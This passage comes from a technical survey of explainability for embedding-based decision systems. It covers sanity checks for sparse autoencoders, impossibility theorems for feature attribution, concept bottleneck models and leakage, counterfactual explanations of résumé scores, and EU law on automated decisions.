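Randomisation tests have cast more doubt on sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on a random network can produce directions that are nearly as easy to describe as those from a trained network, possibly because a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. *SAEBench* (2025) found a similarly small difference in how easy the directions were to describe, but autoencoders trained on the trained network did much better on most measures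 that use labelled concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. When the researchers edited the model's internal vectors to change specific facts, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. The baselines were partly trained. One let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, and its remaining parts were trained as usual. Even so, a result like the 85.9% in Park and colleagues' odd-one-out test is hard to interpret without the corresponding result for a random dictionary.

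### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also build a case where they know the right answer, such as the noun-counting encoder used to test BiLRP. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%, so that the classifier relied increasingly on the shortcut instead of on real concepts. As it did, the paper's method gave less credit to real concepts. This decrease correlated with the drop in accuracy caused by the shortcut, at 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other.

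That is good evidence that the method tracks how much a model relies on a shortcut overall, but weaker evidence about any single decision. A real cause may also be much subtler than a planted one.

Such tests also need a control in which the planted feature is present but useless. Without this control, Clark and colleagues' five methods would have passed, because they highlighted the watermark in the model that relied on it.

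Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 directions in artificial vectors of 100 numbers, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the vectors' variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct embeddings fairly well using directions other than the ones the data came from.

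### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation should help someone predict how the model treats inputs they haven't tried. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple test of this, in which a model rewrites a sentence in a way that should change its own answer, and researchers feed the new sentence back to see whether the answer changes.

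An auditor could test an explanation of a similarity score by writing down its predictions before checking them. If "fluent French" is supposed to have raised one résumé's score by 0.05, adding the phrase to similar résumés should raise their scores by about as much. This is the most useful of the tests because it checks the kind of conclusion people draw from explanations.

Testing an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's decisions can mislead if the decisions are too easy to predict. Most people would guess that a welding advert favours welders, so the auditor needs to compare predictions made with and without the explanation. A wrong explanation may also predict well until someone tests it on a case that exposes the error. The label "shipbuilding", for example, would predict well until someone tried it on a welder from elsewhere.

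### Credits that add up can still be wrong

Many different tables of credits can sum to the same score, but even a single credit that accounts for the whole score can mislead.

Suppose a score depends only on years of experience. It is 0.5 at zero years, falls steadily to 0.3 at five years, then rises at the same rate, passing 0.5 at ten. The method compares a candidate who has ten years of experience with a reference of zero years. The credit for experience must equal the difference in score, so it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But one more year would raise the candidate's score by 0.04. The method would also give experience zero credit if the model scored everyone 0.5, although an extra year would then have no effect.

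Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general result, which appeared in a journal in 2024. It covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the credits sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own.

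Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that computes Shapley values. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that some reference values lie outside the range of interest, and that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this last condition.

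Now suppose an auditor uses the credits to decide whether the output responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when it does, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it doesn't, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. So without further knowledge of the model, the credits are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same is true when deciding whether to raise or lower a feature.

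This is a worst-case result, and real training may rarely produce models like those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

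The theorem probably applies to some explanations of similarity scores too. If the advert stays fixed and its reference has a zero embedding, one résumé feature's credits in an integrated-Jacobian table add up to exactly its integrated-gradients credit. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that crediting single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, as "welder" and "welding" would be, and proposes crediting groups of features instead.

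Linear models cause no trouble, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. Querying the model repeatedly also works. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten features and an output that can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. The test would detect over 90% of such effects, with no false alarms.

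### When an explanation carries information

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being informative. For example, "You scored 0.6 because the model gave you 0.6" is faithful but tells the applicant nothing new. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines when an explanation tells people more about the model than the decision alone does.

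They begin with F, the set of all models that the recipient considers possible. The decision rules out some of these, leaving F_predict. The explanation may rule out more, leaving F_explain. For a random sample S of other inputs, F_predict|S is the set of all combinations of outputs that the remaining models could give on that sample. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

Pr( F_explain|S is strictly smaller than F_predict|S ) > 0

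In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out behaviour on other inputs that the decision alone left possible.

For example, suppose a model gives a candidate with two years' experience a score of 0.6, and the explanation is that the score rises at that point by 0.1 a year. If the recipient knows that the score rises in a straight line with experience, they can work out that a candidate with five years gets 0.9. If the line may have small wiggles, the slope at two years may hold only near that point, and the score at five years could be almost anything.

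The main results follow the same pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | Limits on the slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Anchor (a rule such as "five or more years", with the share of cases for which it holds) | A tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The maximum depth, or that the rule has no exceptions |
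| Counterfactual (an input that gets a different decision) | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth, or that no closer input would change the decision |

The last row is hard to apply in practice, because software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. A complex enough model can satisfy each explanation within a tiny region and behave in any way elsewhere.

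To draw conclusions from such explanations, an auditor therefore has to assume that the model is simple in some specific way, and needs a reason to believe it. The model's owner could supply this information along with the explanation.

For embedding-based decisions, part of the assumption holds automatically. A dot product with a known advert's embedding is linear in the résumé's embedding, so anyone who has both embeddings can calculate exactly how a change to the résumé's embedding would change the dot product. The encoder is harder to deal with, because the auditor would need a limit on how quickly the embedding can change as the text changes.

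Günther and colleagues proved their results only for data in tables and left text for future work. Their standard is also strict, since it counts only behaviour that the recipient can rule out with certainty. Explanations that fail it might still give the recipient reason to think some behaviour is less likely.

### Methods disagree, and can agree on an error

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. For one film review, Basu and Chakraborty found that attention highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive" while gradients highlighted "a" and "movie". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5.

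Some of these disagreements are harmless because the methods answer different questions. In the years-of-experience example, the credit is 0 against a reference of zero years and 0.2 against a reference of five years, and both are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that the methods explain the same output, divide the input in the same way, use the same reference and have run long enough to be accurate. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if all of these conditions hold. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the differences to how methods hide features and how they treat interactions, and looks for groups of inputs on which the methods agree.

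A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations look harmless.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw explanations written by the AI. With explanations, people followed 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% without them. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy improved because people agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. The best-performing group was right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% it would have reached by always following the advice.

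Some participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. This made them follow the overall advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. An auditor comparing two attribution methods could also mistake agreement for evidence of accuracy.

Other studies are mixed:

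- In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI disagreed with people's first answer and was wrong, they switched to its answer about a third of the time.
- *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations citing evidence didn't make fact-checkers rely more on wrong advice than no explanation did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to cover the same experiment, reports no significant effect on over-reliance in either direction, although participants found the explanations helpful.
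- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.
- When a tool for diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces was wrong, participants' confidence fell more if they also saw which areas it had used, according to *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. The uncertainty was too large to draw a conclusion.

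Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. Heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system but had an unclear effect on their decisions. Explanations using examples or concepts did better in several studies. Overall, explanations can improve average accuracy, but there is little evidence that they help people notice when the model is wrong, which a recruiter or police officer reviewing a match most needs to do.

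### Combine several methods, or stop using them?

One approach is to use several methods and treat their agreement as evidence. *XALIGN* (2026) presents disagreement as useful too, because investigating it can reveal how the model behaves. Basu and Chakraborty offer some support for combining tests. In the few cases where they could tell independently whether an explanation was good, the deletion and replacement tests gave the same result.

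Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they fail for different reasons. If two methods are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. If they share a weakness, both could be wrong as much as 20% of the time. Clark and colleagues' five methods all highlighted the watermark, so five matching heatmaps gave little more evidence than one. It is better to pair a gradient method with rewriting the text and scoring it again, because the second check doesn't depend on gradients.

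Rudin took the opposing view in 2019, arguing that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for serious decisions because such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can interpret directly. The theorems and the human studies both strengthen this argument. Günther and colleagues, who cite Rudin, still consider post-hoc explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where a wrong lead does little harm.

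Rudin's position is less convincing when an auditor uses an explanation to decide what to test than when the explanation is the only justification given to a rejected applicant, who usually can't test it. If a table of credits suggests that an applicant passed because of the word "forklift", the auditor can replace the word, score the résumé again, and repeat this with other résumés. The evidence then comes from comparing the scores, so it is valid even if the table was wrong.

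## Do models built on named concepts explain themselves?

Rudin's alternative to post-hoc explanation is a model that people can read directly. Such a model is easy to picture when it is a short list of rules about age and criminal record. It is harder to picture for photographs or résumés, because someone first has to choose the terms the model should use. Researchers often choose named concepts, such as "striped chest" or "has a welding certificate".

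### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which a journal published in 2019, argues against black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated to understand or that a company keeps secret. The case has five premises:

1. Accuracy doesn't require a black box. US courts use a secret model called COMPAS, with over 130 factors, in bail and parole decisions. On data from one Florida county, three rules predict rearrest about as well. They predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors.
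2. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. A simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong for one person in ten, nobody knows for which one.
3. Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. Rudin shows a picture of a dog whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical.
4. It is hard to combine a black box's output with outside knowledge. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this.
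5. Complicated systems invite mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of 130 answers, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that good interpretable models exist. A finite dataset usually permits many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain serious decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

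The first premise is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as age, as Rudin says. For images, Rudin pointed to prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, and reported that they were about as accurate as ordinary networks. However, in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) found that their prototype network was right 66.4% of the time on photographs of 200 bird species, compared with 79.1% for an ordinary network. Both scored 99.4% on handwritten digits. Boubekki and Clemmensen recovered most of the lost accuracy on birds, reaching 78.6%, by keeping the ordinary network and assigning each picture to the species with the nearest typical embedding, but this makes only the last step readable.

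The second premise proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. In the earlier example, "Removing welding lowers A's score from 0.96 to 0.48" is exactly true and much shorter than the model. Rudin's objection applies best to the kind of explanation the paper defines, a second model that imitates the first.

Calling a model "self-explainable" doesn't show that it explains its decisions well, either. Boubekki and Clemmensen prove that an ordinary image classifier meets a common formal definition of the term if its final weights are treated as prototypes. Those weights had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with images of their own class.

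### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then decides only from those:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, ĉ is a list of concept scores and ŷ is the decision. Suppose a hiring model uses three concepts, each 0 or 1, and computes

p = σ(3 × certificate + 2 × five years' experience + 1 × forklift licence − 4)

An applicant with the experience and the forklift licence but no certificate scores σ(−1) = 0.27. If the cut-off is 0.5, the model rejects them, and anyone can see that a certificate would have raised the score to 0.88.

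The concept detectors can be built on top of an ordinary embedding. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built their model from an unchanged encoder, one small classifier per concept, and a linear model that combines the classifiers' outputs. The small classifiers are essentially probes, except that the decision is computed from their outputs. The bottleneck doesn't explain why a detector gave the output "no certificate", so an auditor still needs the methods for ordinary embeddings to investigate that.

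The main drawback is lower accuracy, because the listed concepts rarely cover everything that matters. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) removed a substantial share of the concepts from two datasets. Even with the true values of the remaining concepts, the best accuracy fell from 100% to 83.6% for bird species and from 99.9% to 84.0% for skin lesions.

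### Giving each concept a vector

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to avoid this cost by replacing each concept's single number with a vector. For every input, the model produces two vectors per concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It then mixes them:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The decision layer receives the mixtures for all the concepts. If an applicant's vectors for "certificate" are c⁺ = (1, 0.4) and c⁻ = (−1, 0.4), and p is 0.1, the mixture is (−0.8, 0.4). The first number reflects the certificate. The second is 0.4 whether or not the applicant has one, so it can carry any information that helps the decision.

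The extra room improves accuracy. On one artificial task, the vectors beat single-number bottlenecks by up to 45 percentage points. On a task that sorts celebrity photographs into 256 classes with only six concepts, they beat a network trained without concepts by about 5 points.

The names in a concept embedding model may describe only part of what the model uses. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves the accuracy of these models essentially unchanged. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on 28 bird concepts and found that a linear model could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They took this as a sign that the vectors are meaningful. It also means that someone who reads only the 28 names misses some of the information in the vectors, although part of the result may come from bird features that tend to occur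 together.

### Leakage and how to measure it

Leakage occurs when a model's representation of a concept contains more information about the outcome, or about other concepts, than the concept's true value does. It can occur even when the representation is a single number rather than a vector. Suppose every applicant has a welding certificate, and a model gives "certificate" a score of 0.9 for those the employer later hired and 0.7 for the rest. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model correctly identifies every applicant as certified. But the scores also completely separate the hired applicants from the rest, which the true values can't do because they are the same for everyone.

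Parisini and colleagues measure this with the concepts-task leakage score:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

I(a, b) is the mutual information between a and b, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. In the example, I(c, y) is zero and I(ĉ, y) equals H(y), so CTL is at its maximum of 1. A companion score measures what each concept reveals about the others.

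Leakage doesn't always show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both identified every concept and every outcome correctly on a dataset of simple 3D shapes. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model stayed just as accurate, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second model's decision layer had learned to use information in the scores that the true values don't contain. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

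*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers a simpler test, in which a developer shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels are useless, so any accuracy beyond guessing must come from leaked information. The paper reports that leakage is strong in a model that obtains its concepts without human labels, because the model's decision layer reads continuous concept scores.

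A low leakage score isn't always good news. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives these averages from a single training run:

| Design | CTL |
|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.0523 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 |
| ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions | 0.1084 |
| ECBM, an energy-based design | 0.0017 |

ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so even a perfectly clean concept list could explain nothing about the decision.

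Developers can prevent leakage by training the detectors separately from the decision layer and rounding their scores to 0 or 1. In the hiring example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1. This brings back the accuracy problem, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that preventing leakage isn't worth the lost accuracy. With 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified the right species 47.6% of the time. A model that added 500 unnamed numbers to the same concepts reached 73.3%, and it recognised the named concepts about equally well. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the model without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than the same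 partial explanation of a poor one.

The similar weights are good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts sensibly. They are weaker evidence of how it uses the 500 unnamed numbers, which could have a large combined effect even if few of them are individually important. The unnamed numbers added 26 points of accuracy, and a person reading the 22 concepts can't tell what information they contributed. That may be fine for classifying birds, but in hiring, that information could include the applicant's gender.

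### Correcting a concept

Named concepts also allow intervention, in which a person corrects a concept's value and the model updates its decision. If the hiring model wrongly marked an applicant's certificate as 0, a recruiter can change it to 1, and the result rises from 0.27 to 0.88. In a concept embedding model, the correction sets p to 1, so the vector changes from (−0.8, 0.4) to (1, 0.4).

Correcting one of a model's errors can make its decision worse. Suppose an applicant has a certificate but neither the experience nor the forklift licence, and should be rejected. The model misses the certificate and wrongly detects the experience. Its output is σ(−2) = 0.12, so it correctly rejects the applicant despite the two errors. If the recruiter corrects only the certificate, the output rises to σ(1) = 0.73 and the model accepts the applicant. Correcting the experience as well lowers the output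 to 0.27, and the model rejects the applicant again.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call this intervention harm and find more of it when the concept list is incomplete. They found that Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy, training the model to do well once someone has corrected every concept, doesn't reliably protect against partial corrections, which are what a busy reviewer would make. Penalizing the model whenever one more correction increases its error reduced the harm substantially. They also proved that when one of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage holds only approximately, corrections can do arbitrarily large harm. Like the impossibility theorem for attribution, this is a worst-case result.

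A model that responds well to corrections may still leak. Concept embedding models are given corrected concepts during training, and Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets the vector for the correct answer had come to contain more information about the outcome than the vector for the wrong one. In those cases, a person who supplies the right answer also selects the more informative vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that these models tolerate a few wrong corrections, and suggested that even the wrong vectors contain useful information. This protects against slips, but it also makes the decision depend less on what the person entered.

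This matters only if people use the feature. Bogani and colleagues had 705 people judge either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model used six concepts and classified about 80% of the items correctly.

| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
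| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with the option to correct concepts | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were too small to distinguish from chance. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. This is one of the few results in which an explanation helped people avoid a model's error, though the sparrow study found no clear effect of this kind.

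About a third of the participants who could correct concepts never did. The rest were 86% accurate on the sparrows, significantly better than with the answer alone. These people may just have been more motivated, although the same comparison showed no benefit for emails, where it is harder to tell whether a concept such as "time pressure" is present.

### Similarity scores with readable parts

Bottleneck models classify one input, whereas a search system compares two. Opitz and colleagues describe three designs that build the explanation into the comparison.

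S3BERT is the encoder mentioned earlier that keeps aspects of meaning in separate blocks. Its developers converted sentences into graphs that record things like number, negation and who did what to whom. They then trained each block so that its similarity score matched the similarity of the corresponding parts of the graphs. Before any scaling, the total is a sum over blocks:

a · b = a₁ · b₁ + a₂ · b₂ + … + r_a · r_b

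Rotating the numbers within a block changes none of these terms, so the arbitrary choice of axes no longer matters. Only a block's similarity has a meaning, and the individual numbers are still unreadable. The last term comes from a residual block, which covers whatever the named aspects miss, much as the 500 unnamed numbers do in the bird model.

Another design makes every number in the embedding readable by having a language model answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each text. The embedding is the list of answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If an advert has (1, 1, 0, 1) and a résumé has (1, 0, 1, 1), their dot product is 2, because the answer to the first and fourth questions is yes for both. Opitz and colleagues report that such embeddings don't yet seem to perform as well as ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find questions that suit every text. Developers can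 also train a smaller encoder to imitate the answers, but if it outputs decimals instead of 0 or 1, leakage could presumably return.

ColBERT keeps one vector per token instead of one per text. For each token in the query, it finds the most similar token vector in the document, and it adds up these best scores:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The software can show which pairs it matched without any further computation, and the pairs account for the whole score. But each matched vector also reflects the surrounding words, because the encoder has already mixed each token with its context. Suppose a query contains "forklift", with the vector (1, 0), and a résumé contains "forklift licence". After mixing, the résumé's vector at "forklift" is (0.6, 0.8) and its vector at "licence" is (0.8, 0.6). The best match for the query's "forklift" is then "licence", with a score of 0.8. A recruiter who saw those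 two words linked might assume that any licence would do, when the match depends on the word next to "licence". Replacing "forklift" with "driving" in the résumé and scoring it again would expose the mistake.

### What an auditor gains and still has to check

| Design | What the auditor can read | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule list | The whole decision | Whether the inputs are correct and the rules are fair |
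| Bottleneck with separately trained yes/no concepts | Every step after the concepts | Detector errors, missing concepts, partial corrections |
| Bottleneck with continuous scores | The weight of each concept | The same, plus leakage |
| Concept embedding | Which concepts the model detected | What else the vectors contain, and whether wrong concepts change the decision |
| S3BERT | Each named aspect's share of the score | The size of the residual share, and whether blocks track their aspects on real texts |
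| Yes-or-no questions | Which answers two texts share | Whether the answers are right, and what no question covers |
| ColBERT | Which token vectors matched | Which words produced the match |

If a design leaves room for unnamed information, an auditor can ask the developer to train a version without it and report the accuracy of both. Rudin similarly proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. A gap as large as the 26 points in the bird example would mean that much of the accuracy depends on unnamed information. If there were almost no gap, the developer would need a good reason not to use the version that relies only on named concepts.

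## What can the person affected be told, and what does the law require?

A table of token pairs or a list of concept directions is of little use to someone whose résumé was rejected. A company can explain the decision more clearly by showing the person similar cases and their outcomes, or by telling them what change would have led to a different decision. Several laws now require some explanation, though they rarely specify a method.

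### Explaining a decision with similar cases

An embedding-based system already measures how close inputs are, so finding similar cases takes little computation. Suppose a moderation filter like GovTech's blocks a comment. The deployer could find the five closest texts in the training data and tell the writer that people had labelled four of them as insults. Most writers would understand this without knowing what an embedding is.

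But the closest examples may not be what caused the decision. To find the cause, an investigator would have to remove examples from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the decision changes. Research on knowledge graphs offers an example of each approach. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (insulin, treats, diabetes). A model gives every entity and relation an embedding, computes a score for each possible triple, and uses the scores to predict which facts are missing.

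Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent to Lucid*, explain such guesses from their nearest neighbours. In their example, a model predicts that the virus that causes Covid-19 enters cells in the airways through a receptor called ACE2. Their method, KGEPrisma, works like this:

1. Combine the embeddings of the two entities and the relation, and find the training triples with the closest combined embeddings.
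2. Collect the neighbouring pairs that the predicted relation really does connect. For each one, make a false pair by replacing one of its entities with a random one.
3. Follow the links around every pair for a few steps, and count the patterns that appear, such as "has a protein that binds to".
4. Train a simple model to tell the true pairs from the false ones by these patterns. Pairs closer to the prediction count for more.
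5. Take the patterns that helped most and fill in the actual facts.

The resulting explanation is that the virus is related to the one that causes SARS, that both have a spike protein, and that the SARS virus uses its spike to bind to ACE2. A biologist can check each of these facts. The method requires no retraining, and Wehner and colleagues report that its explanations were more faithful than those of existing methods. A possible weakness is that random replacements are too easy to spot. If a false pair links a virus to a city, any pattern involving proteins will show that it is false, whether or not the embedding model used that pattern.

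Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, define one type of explanation by removal. A "necessary" explanation is the smallest set of training facts whose removal does the most damage to the prediction's rank:

effect = (rank after removing the facts and retraining) − (rank before)

If removing one fact moves a prediction from 1st place to 16th, and removing a different set of two facts moves it to 31st, the effects are 15 and 30 places. Lonardi and colleagues argue that neither explanation is better, because one is shorter and the other has a larger effect. Retraining the model takes a lot of computation, so most methods only estimate the effect.

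These methods also measure only how much the facts change the prediction, not what they mean. An applicant who learned that a rejection depended on three old hiring records couldn't do anything about it, although an auditor might well want to see those records.

Another problem with similar cases is that nobody has explained why they count as similar. Suppose résumé E has the embedding (0.96, 0.28), which is very close to résumé B's embedding of (1, 0), and E's score of 0.8 is also below the threshold of 0.9. Telling B's owner that a similar applicant failed too doesn't explain either result. The two texts could be close because of the applicants' skills, their writing style or the length of the documents.

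The choice of vectors also affects which cases are closest. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) compared images' nearest neighbours using two kinds of vector. On average, 65.4% of the neighbours showed the same kind of thing as the original image when the vectors were a network's ordinary internal ones, and 71.3% did when the vectors recorded how much each feature contributed to the output. Similar cases are therefore more useful if the explanation also states what they have in common, as KGEPrisma's does.

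Privacy is also a problem, because showing B's owner the résumé of someone who passed would reveal that person's work history. Removing the name may not help much, since a list of employers and dates can be enough to identify someone. A company could instead write a fictional résumé, then embed it to check that it is close to the real one and gets a similar score. It could also report only totals, such as "46 of the 50 résumés closest to yours failed", which protects the other applicants better but explains very little.

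### Finding the smallest change that would have been enough

A counterfactual explanation avoids other people's data altogether. To find one, software has to solve this problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to s(x′) ≥ t

Here x is the original résumé, x′ is a changed version, d measures how different they are, s is the similarity score with the advert, and t is the threshold.

The problem is easiest to solve in the embedding space. The advert is at (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees from B. A score of 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees, so B has to turn about 27 degrees toward the advert, to (0.89, 0.46). This answer is correct, but B's owner can't edit B's coordinates directly.

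There may also be no résumé with that embedding. People change texts by whole words, so real résumés occupy separate points in the space, and the nearest one that passes may be further away. A careless search can also find points that the encoder could never produce. The point (1.18, 0.24) is closer to B than (0.89, 0.46) is, and its dot product with the advert is 0.9. But its length is 1.2, and if the system scales every embedding to length one, its score falls to 0.75. Converting the point back into words may not work either, as BehnamGhader and colleagues found with ordinary embeddings.

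The search therefore has to edit the text itself and score each new version. The smallest edits are often changes of wording. For example, "GTAW" is another name for TIG welding, and an applicant who used it might score lower against an advert that asks for "TIG welding". Suppose an investigator tries three edits to résumé B and gets these made-up results:

| Change | New score | What it suggests |
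|---|---|---|
| "GTAW" becomes "TIG welding" | 0.91 | The applicant had the skill but used the wrong word for it |
| A welding certificate is added | 0.93 | A qualification would have helped |
| The first name is replaced | 0.90 | The system may discriminate |

All three counterfactuals are true of the model. The first edit doesn't change the applicant's qualifications, so it gives reason to doubt the threshold rather than the applicant. An employer that mentioned only the certificate would tell the truth but hide the evidence of discrimination. Reporting several counterfactuals, or letting applicants choose changes to test, would be safer.

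Software can also restrict the search to résumés that the applicant could truthfully submit, and replace d with the effort each change would take. Rewording a line takes a minute, while earning a certificate may take months. Both steps make sense for advising applicants, but an auditor should drop the restriction, because the changes that no applicant should have to make, such as using a different name, are the ones that reveal discrimination.

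Counterfactuals can also go out of date. In a ranking, B has to beat particular rivals, who will be different next time. Even with a fixed threshold, retraining the encoder can shift everyone's scores, as it did at ManpowerGroup. An applicant could spend six months earning a certificate, then find that it no longer raises their score, or that the system would now accept them without it.

### When does a score count as a decision?

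The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on automated decisions about people. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

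In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed how these rules apply when one company computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to predict whether the person will repay a loan. This is similar to judging someone by their nearest neighbours.

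A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about this, it told her the score and broadly how it was calculated. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that producing SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision, because lenders relied on it so heavily. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, there would have been a gap in the law. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain anything, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had computed it.

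The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If an employer interviews only people whose match score exceeds a threshold, the score arguably decides who gets rejected. The argument is also fairly strong if recruiters open only the first 20 profiles in a ranking, since no human considers the person in 21st place. It is weaker if recruiters often choose people with low scores. However, the ruling concerned credit and depended on evidence of how banks behaved. Someone challenging a hiring system would need similar evidence of how recruiters use it.

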